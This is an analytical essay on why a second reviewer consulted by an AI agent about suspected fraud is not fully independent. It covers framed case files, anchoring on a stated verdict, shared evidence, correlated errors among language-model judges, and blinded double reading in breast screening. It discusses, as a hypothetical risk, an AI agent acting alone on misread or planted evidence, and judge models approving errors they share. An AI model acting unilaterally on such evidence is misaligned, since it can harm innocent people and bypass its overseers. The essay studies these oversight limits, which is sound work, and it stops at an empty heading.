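# How shared evidence and framing limit the independence of a second reviewer

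## What a consulted reviewer is shown

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as opening files, running searches and sending messages. Companies give agents access to their accounts, mail and code, and an agent may come across something that looks like wrongdoing during ordinary work. The agent, here called the consulting agent, may then ask a reviewer for a second opinion. The reviewer can be a person, a different model, or another running instance of the same model. A second opinion is a safeguard because the reviewer may catch a mistake that the consulting agent missed. How well it works depends on how independent the reviewer's judgment is, which depends largely on what the consulting agent shows the reviewer.

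Suppose a company has an agent reconcile its invoices by matching every payment in the ledger to an invoice and every invoice to a contract. Most of them match, but the agent can't find a contract for nine payments to one supplier. It searches the finance department's mail for the supplier's name and finds a message in which a manager tells staff to delete the supplier's old records. The agent then asks a reviewer whether this is fraud.

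The manager may be stealing. Paying a sham supplier is a common way to take money out of a company, and people who do it have reason to destroy the records. But the legal department may keep the contract in a system the agent cannot open, and the manager may have been deleting duplicate entries after a change of accounting software. This hypothetical case leaves the answer open because the reviewer faces much the same difficulty either way.

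### From source record to case file

The source record is the original material before anyone selects from it or summarises it. Here it consists of the ledger, the mailbox, the contract folder and the logs of who changed what. A reviewer with access to all of it could still miss things that were never recorded, such as an agreement made by telephone, but it could choose which parts to examine.

The agent selects what the reviewer sees, copying nine of several thousand ledger lines and one message from the mailbox. The reviewer doesn't see the replies to that message, or the routing data that would help establish where it came from and who could have altered it. The easiest omission to overlook is the rest of the ledger. A missing contract means a good deal if this supplier is the only one without a contract in that folder, but very little if sixty others also lack one, and the reviewer can't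 tell which is the case from nine lines about a single supplier.

Some of the selection can happen before the agent thinks of consulting anyone. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task may exceed it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically condenses the conversation as it nears that limit. According to Anthropic's best-practices guide for the tool, the condensed version keeps things such as code patterns, file states and key decisions. An agent working on the invoices under a similar scheme might therefore keep its conclusion that the supplier has no contract but lose the record of the search behind it, including the search terms and the folder name.

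The agent then paraphrases the excerpts. "No contract found in the finance folder" becomes "no contract", and a request to delete old records becomes an order to destroy evidence. Each change is small, and a hurried person might well make the same ones. But the reviewer can no longer see the original wording and may have lost the order of events. The reviewer also cannot tell how sure the agent was of each item, because findings and guesses are written in the same tone.

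Last, the agent adds its conclusion that the payments appear to be fraudulent, which is the first verdict, and asks the reviewer to confirm it. Nobody who later compares the two opinions can tell what the reviewer would have concluded without seeing the first verdict, even though adding it removes no facts from the file. The excerpts, summary and first verdict make up the case file, which is everything the consulting agent forwards.

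In current software, the case file can be a single piece of text. Anthropic's developer documentation describes "subagents", separate instances that a main agent starts to handle part of a job. A subagent normally starts without access to the main agent's conversation and receives from it only the prompt that the main agent writes. The documentation therefore advises putting any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs into that prompt. This is sound advice for delegating work, but these items have very different effects on a second opinion. A file path lets a reviewer with the right tools open the original, while including a decision reveals the first verdict.

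Developers can also let the agent start a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far. A fork has everything that is still in the agent's conversation, which avoids many of the problems caused by excerpting, but it also has the agent's reasoning and conclusion. Only the fork's final message goes back to the main agent, which may summarise it in its own reply unless the developer instructs it to keep the wording. The person reading that reply may therefore get the second opinion in the words of the agent it was supposed to check.

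Programmers already use second opinions of this kind, though their practice differs from the invoice case. Anthropic recommends that before treating a coding task as done, the user have a subagent review the "diff", the list of changed lines, without the reasoning that led to the change. Lecture slides from UT Austin compare two ways of requesting a review. An agent that reviews its change within the same conversation still has its own explanation in view, which makes agreement "the easy continuation", while a new instance starts from the diff. The slides add that the new instance is no cleverer than the old one, but is useful because it has no earlier approval to defend.

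This is convincing for code, largely because version-control software generates the diff mechanically and includes every changed line, so the agent under review doesn't choose what goes in. A suspicion of fraud comes with no equivalent record, so the consulting agent writes whatever the reviewer receives. Starting a new instance keeps out the agent's reasoning only if the agent leaves it out of the prompt.

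### What independence means

Two judgments are independent if, once the truth is fixed, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. The truth has to be fixed because competent judges often agree simply by being right, which is no sign of dependence. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly sees fraud in one out of ten innocent cases. If its judgment is independent of the agent's, it will also be wrong in about one out of ten of the innocent cases where the agent wrongly saw fraud. If it is wrong in six out of ten of them, either the agent's mistakes are influencing the reviewer or something is misleading both. The reviewer's agreement is then weaker evidence of fraud than it appears, by an amount that can be calculated using probability theory.

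Independence can fail in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The reviewer may know the first verdict. Knowing it can pull their own judgment toward it, an effect called anchoring, even when they have the whole source record open. The remedy seems simple. The agent can leave its conclusion out of the case file, or someone can withhold it until the reviewer has recorded a judgment.

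The reviewer may also be reading a slanted account. Framing is the effect that selection, order and wording have on how a judge sees the same facts. Even without its conclusion, the invoice file still opens with a missing contract, describes the email as an order to destroy evidence, and leaves out every supplier whose payments raised no question. The request is also part of the framing. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps in a piece of code will usually report some, even when the work is sound, because that was the request. Given the same nine lines, the same reviewer would probably answer "is this fraud?" and "what might explain these payments?" differently.

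Finally, the agent and the reviewer may rely on the same evidence. This does no harm while the evidence is accurate. It becomes a problem when the evidence is misleading, meaning that forgery, error or omission makes it point to the wrong answer even for someone who reads it competently. If somebody forged the email, it can deceive both the agent and the reviewer even when the reviewer reads every original in full, with no summary or verdict, and careful reading may make no difference. Only evidence from another source would help, such as a call to the supplier or the legal department's own files.

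Omissions can fall under either of these last two headings, depending on where they occur. Leaving an exculpatory reply out of the agent's excerpts is framing, and a reviewer who opens the mailbox will find the reply. But if the manager gave the explanation in person, it was never in the mailbox, and a reviewer who looks there will miss it just as the agent did.

### Why an agent would consult at all

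*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models and plays a part in training them. One of its examples, which is close to the invoice case, shows why a second opinion is wanted. In the middle of a task, Claude discovers evidence that an operator, meaning a business that has deployed the model, is running a massive financial fraud that will harm thousands of people. No explicit guideline covers the situation. To intervene, Claude would have to decide on its own whether the evidence is conclusive, whether intervening is the best response, whether the good it would do justifies the risk of a mistake, and whether the case really lies outside its normal operation.

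The passage then lists the obstacles. Claude often has limited context, so it may not know of a legitimate business reason for what it sees, whether other people already know, or whether oversight is under way. It cannot always verify claims, gather more information, take time to reflect or "consult with trusted colleagues before acting". Someone may be deceiving it to trigger a harmful intervention, which is hard to detect within one conversation. Because many copies of the model run at once, its errors can repeat across conversations. A series of plausible steps can also lead it to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on. Askell and Carlsmith say explicitly that the difference lies in Claude's situation, and that none of this means it reasons worse than a human would. They conclude that it should keep a strong prior toward conventional behaviour, and that raising concerns, seeking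 clarification or declining to continue is generally better than acting alone.

Anthropic publishes this text on its website as the final authority on its vision for Claude. It covers the general-access models but not some specialised ones. The dated edition, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), contains substantively the same passage.

A second opinion removes one difficulty on that list, the lack of a colleague to consult. It also offers some protection against a plausible chain of reasoning, since a reviewer who can see the steps may notice that the agent went from "not in this folder" to "does not exist". The reviewer can't notice this if the case file contains only the summary "no contract". The other difficulties remain. A reviewer who works from the file knows no more than the agent about the company's reasons or about inquiries already in progress, and its agreement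 doesn't verify anything. If someone planted the email to provoke an accusation, it can mislead the reviewer as well as the agent, and so can misconduct that developers stage to test whether a model will report it. If the reviewer is a second instance of the same model, its opinion may be another case of the repetition that the passage warns about.

Askell and Carlsmith expect to allow Claude more independent judgment as "tools for context-sharing, verification, and communication develop". Being able to consult a reviewer gives an agent a way to communicate, but it provides verification only if the reviewer can check something the agent could not or did not check.

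*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies give their internal AI systems channels for reporting misconduct and train the systems to use them. In one example, an assistant that monitors AI use across a company notices that someone has changed a safety-relevant test so that it skips three cases, with the note "remove flaky tests". This could be sabotage. The assistant looks up the history of the change and finds that two senior engineers approved it, finds a ticket that documents the unreliable tests, and confirms that improved versions have replaced them. It settles the question from these records, without a second judge, and files no report. A reviewer who received only the change and its note could do little more than estimate how often such notes are honest.

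### A person, another model, another instance

The people best able to supply missing context are often the people under suspicion. The manager who wrote a suspicious email might easily explain it, but a guilty manager who is asked about it could delete the remaining evidence. *AIs as Whistleblowers* says that before telling a user what it has found, an assistant should consider, among other things, that the user may have crucial context but may also be responsible for the misconduct or accidentally tip off the wrongdoer. The risk of alerting a wrongdoer gives an agent a reason to consult someone further from the events, who will usually know less about them and rely more on the case file.

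The reviewer may be a member of the compliance staff, a model from another developer or a new instance of the consulting agent's own model. A person may remember the supplier or know whom to call. A model with different training may not make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent, while another instance of the same model probably makes many of them. But the agent can send all three the same case file, and if they judge from that file alone, none of them can take the sixty other suppliers into account.

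A human reviewer does not automatically check the underlying evidence, either. Anthropic says of coding agents' permission requests that after the tenth approval "you're not really reviewing anymore". A compliance officer with a queue of alerts from agents is in a similar position, and *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that systems with less context and poorer calibration than human employees could produce enough false alarms to drown out the legitimate reports. The essay leaves open how a reviewer could ask follow-up questions about a report. In the invoice case, one of the most useful questions would be which folder the agent had searched.

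## How much agreement is worth when reviewers share the same evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that still supplies the main argument for asking several people instead of one. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and the members' errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a figure of 94% for fourteen members, with ties broken at random.

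The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because of a shared influence. They may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same faulty method or sat in the same hot room.

### From the truth to the votes

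In Condorcet's model, the truth affects each vote directly, as if each juror had witnessed the crime independently. Jurors in a real trial see only the evidence, and they all see the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004), the truth affects what evidence turns up, and it influences the votes only through that evidence.

They illustrate the consequence with an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will infer that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If Condorcet's assumption held, the ten votes would not help predict the eleventh, because the observer already knows the truth.

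Dietrich and List distinguish two ways of being wrong. They imagine an ideal observer who does not know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. A juror who departs from the ideal observer's interpretation has misread the evidence. If the ideal observer is wrong too, the evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Dietrich and List assume that the truth affects votes only through the evidence, that jurors misread any given body of evidence independently of each other, and that each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as the ideal observer would.

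The main result is that as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' readings of it meet Condorcet's conditions, so the majority's reading approaches the ideal one as jurors are added. But the ideal reading is correct only when the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, even an enormous jury of excellent readers will get one case out of ten wrong. Earlier models allowed for jurors who follow an opinion leader, but this only slowed the approach to certainty as long as the votes were not too highly correlated.

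Dietrich and List's second result concerns proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court wants to know how likely the defendant is to be guilty, given a guilty verdict. This depends on the prior probability of guilt, or how likely guilt was beforehand. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume here that all bodies of evidence are equally easy to read. As the jury grows, a unanimous guilty verdict raises the probability of guilt towards a fixed limit, which is the probability that a defendant is guilty when the evidence points to guilt. If a court requires 95% and the limit is lower, even a unanimous jury cannot justify a conviction, however large it is.

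The competence assumption is generous, because it requires jurors to do better than a coin toss even on the most confusing evidence. A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that jurors face favourable circumstances more often than equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups are still more reliable overall, but their accuracy again has a limit below certainty. When most members misread the evidence, adding members makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The ceiling in Dietrich and List's model is therefore optimistic for reviewers who tend to misread the same files.

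### The invoice case in numbers

Suppose that 10% of cases like the nine unexplained payments are fraud. Damning evidence, such as the email about deleting records, appears in 90% of guilty cases and 10% of innocent ones. Each reviewer, including the consulting agent, reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time. These figures are invented so that we can follow 1,000 cases through the calculation.

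Of these cases, 100 are fraud and 900 are innocent. The evidence is damning in 90 of the guilty cases and 90 of the innocent ones. The agent reads nine-tenths of those files correctly, so it reports fraud in 81 guilty and 81 innocent cases. It also misreads a tenth of the files that contain no damning evidence, which adds 1 guilty case and 81 innocent ones. In total, it reports fraud in 82 guilty cases and 162 innocent ones, so its fraud reports are right in 82 of 244 cases, or about 34%.

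Suppose a second reviewer judges the same evidence, without knowing the first verdict, and also finds fraud. Among the damning files, both reviewers find fraud in about 73 guilty cases and 73 innocent ones. The second reviewer repeats only a tenth of the agent's misreadings of the other files, which adds about 8 innocent cases and almost no guilty ones. Both therefore find fraud in 73 guilty cases and 81 innocent ones, so the probability of fraud is about 47%. Further reviewers remove the remaining misreadings, but the probability can't rise above 50%, because the files are equally damning in 90 guilty cases and 90 innocent ones and no reviewer can tell these apart.

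If each reviewer has separate evidence, fraud is 70% likely when both find it. A reviewer finds fraud in 82% of guilty cases, either by reading damning evidence correctly (0.9 × 0.9) or by misreading evidence that wrongly points to innocence (0.1 × 0.1). By the same reasoning, a reviewer finds fraud in 18% of innocent cases. Both reviewers therefore find fraud in about 67 of the 100 guilty cases (100 × 0.82²) and about 29 of the 900 innocent ones (900 × 0.18²), and 67 is 70% of the combined total.

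| Reviewers who all find fraud | Probability of fraud, shared evidence | Probability of fraud, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 47% | 70% |
| 3 | 49.7% | 91% |
| 5 | just under 50% | 99.5% |
| No limit on number | 50% | 100% |

When n reviewers with shared evidence all agree, there are 90 × 0.9ⁿ + 10 × 0.1ⁿ guilty cases and 90 × 0.9ⁿ + 810 × 0.1ⁿ innocent ones. When their evidence is separate, there are 100 × 0.82ⁿ guilty cases and 900 × 0.18ⁿ innocent ones.

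The gap between the columns is the error from counting shared-evidence verdicts as if each rested on its own evidence. With two verdicts, a person who makes this mistake believes fraud is 70% likely when the evidence supports 47%. With five, the person is almost certain of fraud when the chance is about even. The person can't detect the error from the verdicts alone, because a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. Anyone who receives several opinions should therefore find out how many separate bodies of evidence support them before counting the opinions.

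The size of the gap depends on the invented figures. If the prior probability of fraud were 50%, the ceiling would be 90%. With a 10% prior, reaching 95% would require damning evidence to appear in no more than about one in 190 innocent cases, instead of one in ten, and forgery makes such evidence more common in innocent cases. The right-hand column is also idealised, because it assumes that each reviewer's evidence is misleading independently of the others'. Two messages from the same manager's mailbox would not meet this condition if one person had altered both.

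A better way of combining the verdicts cannot overcome this limit. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that no series of checkers who all work from the same evidence can reach a more reliable decision than the best decision based on that evidence. In the invoice case, even a perfect reader who knew all the rates could conclude only that a damning file makes fraud 50% likely.

Agreement can even be a reason for suspicion. *Too good to be true* (2016) considers witnesses identifying a suspect in police line-ups, a small fraction of which are biased towards the suspect. Honest witnesses often make mistakes, so a long run of identical answers is more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. This reversal does not occur in the invoice case. Reviewers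 respond to damning evidence in the same way whether the manager is guilty or innocent, so unanimity is no more likely when the evidence is misleading than when it is accurate.

### What extra reviewers still correct

A second reviewer can be useful even when it sees the same evidence. In the invoice case, the agent wrongly reports fraud in 162 of every 1,000 cases. The second reviewer disagrees in half of these, mostly where the agent misread a harmless file. If the company acts only when both find fraud, it accuses 81 innocent managers per 1,000 cases, but misses 9 more guilty ones than if it relied on the agent alone. If the second reviewer had separate evidence, the company would wrongly accuse 29.

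Majority voting also improves accuracy, up to the limit that Dietrich and List derive. One reviewer is right about guilt or innocence in 82% of cases, a majority of three in 88%, and a majority of five in 89%. The limit is 90%, which is higher than the 50% in the table because it covers all cases, including the many in which the person is innocent and no incriminating evidence is found.

A second reviewer's disagreement is as informative with shared evidence as with separate evidence, so it deserves full weight. If the second reviewer finds no fraud, the probability falls from 34% to 10% in both versions of the invoice case, because the two opposing verdicts cancel out. Sharing evidence makes the reviewer's agreement less informative and justified disagreement less common.

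The second verdict raises the probability of fraud by 14 percentage points, the third raises it by less than 3, and later verdicts add only a fraction of a point. A company with time to consult five reviewers would learn more by consulting two and using the remaining time to find evidence from another source.

### The effective number of opinions

Researchers often measure dependence between reviewers by the average correlation between their errors, ρ. They score each reviewer 1 on every case the reviewer got wrong and 0 on the rest, calculate the correlation between each pair of reviewers' scores, and average over all pairs. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err on the same cases. The effective number of opinions among n reviewers is then n/(1+(n−1)ρ), a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. This number equals n when ρ is 0 and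 1 when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, it stays below 1/ρ no matter how many reviewers are added.

In the invoice case with shared evidence, each reviewer is wrong 18% of the time, and two reviewers are both wrong 9% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both be wrong 3.24% of the time (0.18 × 0.18). Dividing the excess, 5.76%, by the largest possible excess, 14.76% (0.18 × 0.82), gives a ρ of about 0.39. Any number of such reviewers is therefore worth at most about 2.6 independent ones.

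*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) happened to find almost the same correlation among real language models. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average ρ was 0.391, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority of independent models with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% under independence. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the sentences where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only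 2.67 independent models.

The effective number is a useful warning, but it is an average and can hide a strict limit on the probability that agreement can support. It is the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary from case to case as much as the panel's does, and that variation does not determine how often the whole panel is wrong together. In the invoice case, treating an unlimited panel as 2.6 independent reviewers would give an 84% probability of fraud when they agree, but the true probability cannot exceed 50%.

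In two imaginary panels, every member is right 80% of the time. Members of the first are always right on half of the cases and right 60% of the time on the rest. Members of the second are right 90% of the time on four cases out of five and 40% of the time on the fifth. If members err independently within each case, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.25 for both panels, so neither can be worth more than four independent opinions. But if the first panel is large, its majority vote is almost always right, because most members get even the difficult cases right. If the second is large, its majority vote is wrong on about one case in five, and adding members makes it more certain to be wrong on those cases. Aksu proves more generally that correlation only slows a growing panel's progress towards the truth if members do better than chance in every situation, but creates a permanent error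 rate if they do worse than chance in some.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap in real data. A system that must output an answer from one of its models, whether by voting or by trying to pick the best model for each question, will be wrong whenever all the models are wrong. Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often this happens. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even the low end is above the prediction.

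### Models that make the same mistakes

Kohli's models read short, complete texts, so no missing contract or forged email could have misled them. Their correlated errors must come largely from how models respond to what they read. Models learn from overlapping text, and developers train them in similar ways, so they may misinterpret the same sentence or make the same unjustified inference. Such shared dispositions are a different problem from shared evidence, although either can produce a ρ of 0.39. In the invoice case, a shared disposition might be a tendency to read any request to delete records as a sign of guilt.

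*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of such errors, covers more than 350 models. It measures how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. This measure differs from ρ. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether fraud occurred, two reviewers who are both wrong always give the same answer, so all that matters is how often they are both wrong.

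Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. An agent that consults a stronger model from the same developer may therefore get approval for the mistakes they share.

Consulting another instance of the same model is the extreme case. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an experiment in which students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graduate-level science questions, each fifty times. On 77% of the questions, at least four-fifths of the answers were the same, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but repetition can still fail for the same reason, because every answer can rest on the same misconception. In a smaller, exploratory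 comparison, Ding found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models shared some confident errors.

The evidence suggests that choosing a reviewer from a different model family, meaning a group of related models from one developer, helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most closely correlated pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of opinions fell to 1.93.

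Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may achieve so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement, where both accept the same false claim, is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)). Only the second term depends on the correlation, ρ. The first is the overlap that would occur even if the errors were independent, and switching to a model from a different family reduces it only if the new model is also more accurate.

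Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families by fitting simple classifiers, called probes, to the models' internal activity as they processed true and false claims. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would do better to test a particular pair on cases with known answers than to choose models by developer. Accuracy made more difference than model family did. Probes produced less false agreement than the models' own yes-or-no answers, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated. Similarly, the stronger models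 in Kim and colleagues' study may share a larger proportion of their errors and still make fewer shared errors in total.

It can be hard to tell whether a shared error came from the reviewers' dispositions or from the material they were given. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different type of AI judge at scoring texts against written criteria. On 84 errors that one judge of the other type had made with high confidence, three language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121 or so. One possible explanation in the study is that the criterion and the text together seemed to point clearly to one answer, so differently built judges all gave it. If so, a confidently worded case file could also lead very different reviewers to the same mistake.

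In the invoice example, if the second reviewer is an exact copy that repeats all the agent's misreadings, its agreement adds nothing and the probability of fraud stays at 34%. The 47% in the table assumes that the two misread evidence independently. A reviewer from a different model family could do no better than that without also being more accurate, and none of these studies found that much independence. Even with independent misreadings, raising the probability from 47% to 70% takes separate evidence.

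## Blinded and unblinded second readings in medicine

Breast cancer screening is a good setting for studying how knowing the first verdict affects a second reviewer. In much of Europe, two trained readers examine every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Both see the whole image, so the second reader doesn't rely on excerpts or a summary. Screening services differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and cancers found over the next few years give an idea of how often both readers missed something.

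Radiologists call this practice double reading. Each reader either clears the woman until her next routine screening or recalls her for further tests. Some programmes recall every woman the readers disagree about. Others send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group decides. In blinded double reading, the second reader doesn't know what the first reader decided. Confusingly, some radiologists call the unblinded version "independent".

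A second reader finds cancers that the first one misses. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms in the south of the Netherlands. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. Blinded second readers recalled another 612 women whom the first readers had cleared, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

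Knowing the first decision could reduce that benefit. In a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology, Smith introduced the term "alliterative error" for one radiologist's repetition of another's mistake. Smith suggested that radiologists who read an earlier report before making up their own minds tend to adopt its conclusions. This anchoring can lead the second radiologist to repeat the first one's error, whether that was missing an abnormality or worrying about a harmless finding.

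*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of reading errors, illustrates the risk of relying on earlier reports with the case of a 43-year-old woman. In 2015 a radiologist thought the calcium deposits on her mammogram looked benign. In 2020 a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased and had a suspicious shape, and surgeons later removed a 4.5-centimetre area of early cancer. One case can't establish that the first report caused the delay, because the deposits may really have looked harmless at the time. Measuring the effect requires many readings, some blinded and some not.

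### A million English mammograms

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, looked for alliterative error in the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. The screening software has a setting that replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". This setting was on for 34.2% of the women when the second reader made a decision. A determined second reader could still have found the opinion in the paper notes, but few would have had time.

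The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how often second readers recalled women of average age who were attending for the first time. When the first reader had recalled the woman, blinded second readers also recalled her 69.8% of the time, and unblinded ones 74.7%. When the first reader had cleared her, blinded second readers recalled her 2.33% of the time, and unblinded ones 2.32%. Second readers in this programme therefore seem to have been influenced by the first reader's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision to clear her.

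Cooper and colleagues had only the recorded decisions, so they could not observe how second readers used the information. The pattern may arise because first readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader learns very little from a clearance. A recall is unusual and gives the second reader a reason to search the image for something wrong. Second readers may also worry more about dismissing a colleague's correct recall than about repeating a mistaken one.

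Across all the women, before any statistical adjustment, blinded second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first readers' recalls and unblinded ones with 33.0%. If seeing the first reader's decision explains the whole difference, it prevented about one disagreement in seven. Disagreement leads to arbitration, while a woman recalled by both readers usually goes straight for tests, although some centres also arbitrated recalls on which both readers agreed. First readers recalled 39,407 women in the unblinded group, so roughly 2,200 of them may have missed an arbitration that blinding would have triggered.

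In the invoice case, suppose that the second reviewer judges the same evidence as the agent but sees the agent's verdict first and, like the English readers, drops one in seven of its disagreements. It would then endorse about 93 false accusations per 1,000 cases instead of 81, and the probability of fraud when both agree would fall from 47% to about 45%. Sharing evidence has a much larger effect in this example, lowering that probability from 70% to 47%. A stated verdict may influence an AI reviewer more or less strongly than a radiologist.

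The effect on patients was also small. After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when not. They found cancer in 8.8 women per 1,000 with blinding and 8.6 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The positive predictive value, the proportion of recalled women who had cancer, was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. Blinding was associated with about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women.

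Blinding may not have caused even this difference. Whether a second reader was blinded depended largely on the centre, since 14 centres used blinding almost always, 23 almost never and 6 some of the time. The strongest reason for doubt is that first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). This gap of 0.26 percentage points is more than half the 0.45-point gap among second readers. First readers may have behaved differently because they knew a colleague would see their decision, but the centres that used blinding may also have had more experienced staff or different patients.

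The evidence for alliterative error is stronger than the evidence for better outcomes. Second readers at the blinded centres did not recall fewer of the women whom the first reader had cleared, as they should have if they were just more reluctant to recall anyone. The lower overall recall rate also appeared in the six centres that used both methods, where the odds of recall were about 12% lower with blinding. That comparison reduces the influence of differences between centres, although readers at those six weren't assigned to blinding at random.

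### Why the Dutch results point the other way

Cooper and colleagues found only one earlier study that directly compared the two methods in a screening programme. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) studied 87,487 mammograms from the south of the Netherlands, where the programme switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month. Because the same service used both methods, differences between centres are much less of a problem than in the English data. The programme had no arbitration, so a woman was sent for tests if either reader recalled her.

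| | England, blinded | England, unblinded | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% | 22% | 23% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 83% | 83% | 76% |

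Sensitivity is the proportion of known cancers that screening found. Known cancers also include those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening. England screens women every three years and the Netherlands every two, so comparisons within each country are more meaningful than comparisons between them.

In the Netherlands, blinding the second reader raised sensitivity from 76% to 83%. For every 1,000 women screened, it led to about 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 4.4 more recalls. Some of those recalls led to needle biopsies of harmless tissue. Ultrasound-guided biopsies of this kind rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screenings, and X-ray-guided ones rose from 4.7 to 5.9.

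Blinding produces more disagreements, and the programmes' different rules for handling them explain much of the contrast. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, so blinding led to more recalls. In England, disagreements went to arbiters, who cleared some of the women. When second readers stopped copying the first reader's recalls, the arbiters received more false alarms that they could reject.

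The Dutch researchers later tested this explanation by simulating arbitration, with a third reader settling the disagreements retrospectively. The recall rate fell to 2.2% for blinded reading and 2.3% for unblinded reading, so blinding no longer increased recalls. The proportion of recalled women who had cancer was 31.2% with blinding and 27.5% without, similar to the English pattern. But the third reader also rejected some correct alarms, and sensitivity fell from 83% to 76% for blinded reading and from 76% to 73% for unblinded reading. Blinding produces more disagreements, and how much a programme benefits from them depends on the arbiters' judgment.

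But the arbitration rule doesn't explain everything. When either reader alone can recall a woman, a second reader who copies the first reader's recall changes nothing, because the woman would have gone for tests anyway. Unless the first readers behaved differently in blinded months, the extra Dutch recalls must have been of women the first reader had cleared. Unblinded Dutch second readers therefore seem to have deferred to clearances, whereas English ones did not. It may have been easier to disagree with a clearance in England, where a second reader who did so only sent the woman's images to arbitration, while a Dutch one sent her to hospital on their own authority.

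So the English finding that a first reader's alarm sways the second reader, while a clearance does not, doesn't hold everywhere. The Dutch region has since replaced unblinded with blinded reading, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*. Cooper and colleagues note, however, that earlier European guidelines recommended blinding, while the later version they cite makes no recommendation on it outside research.

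### Pathologists who saw a contrary diagnosis

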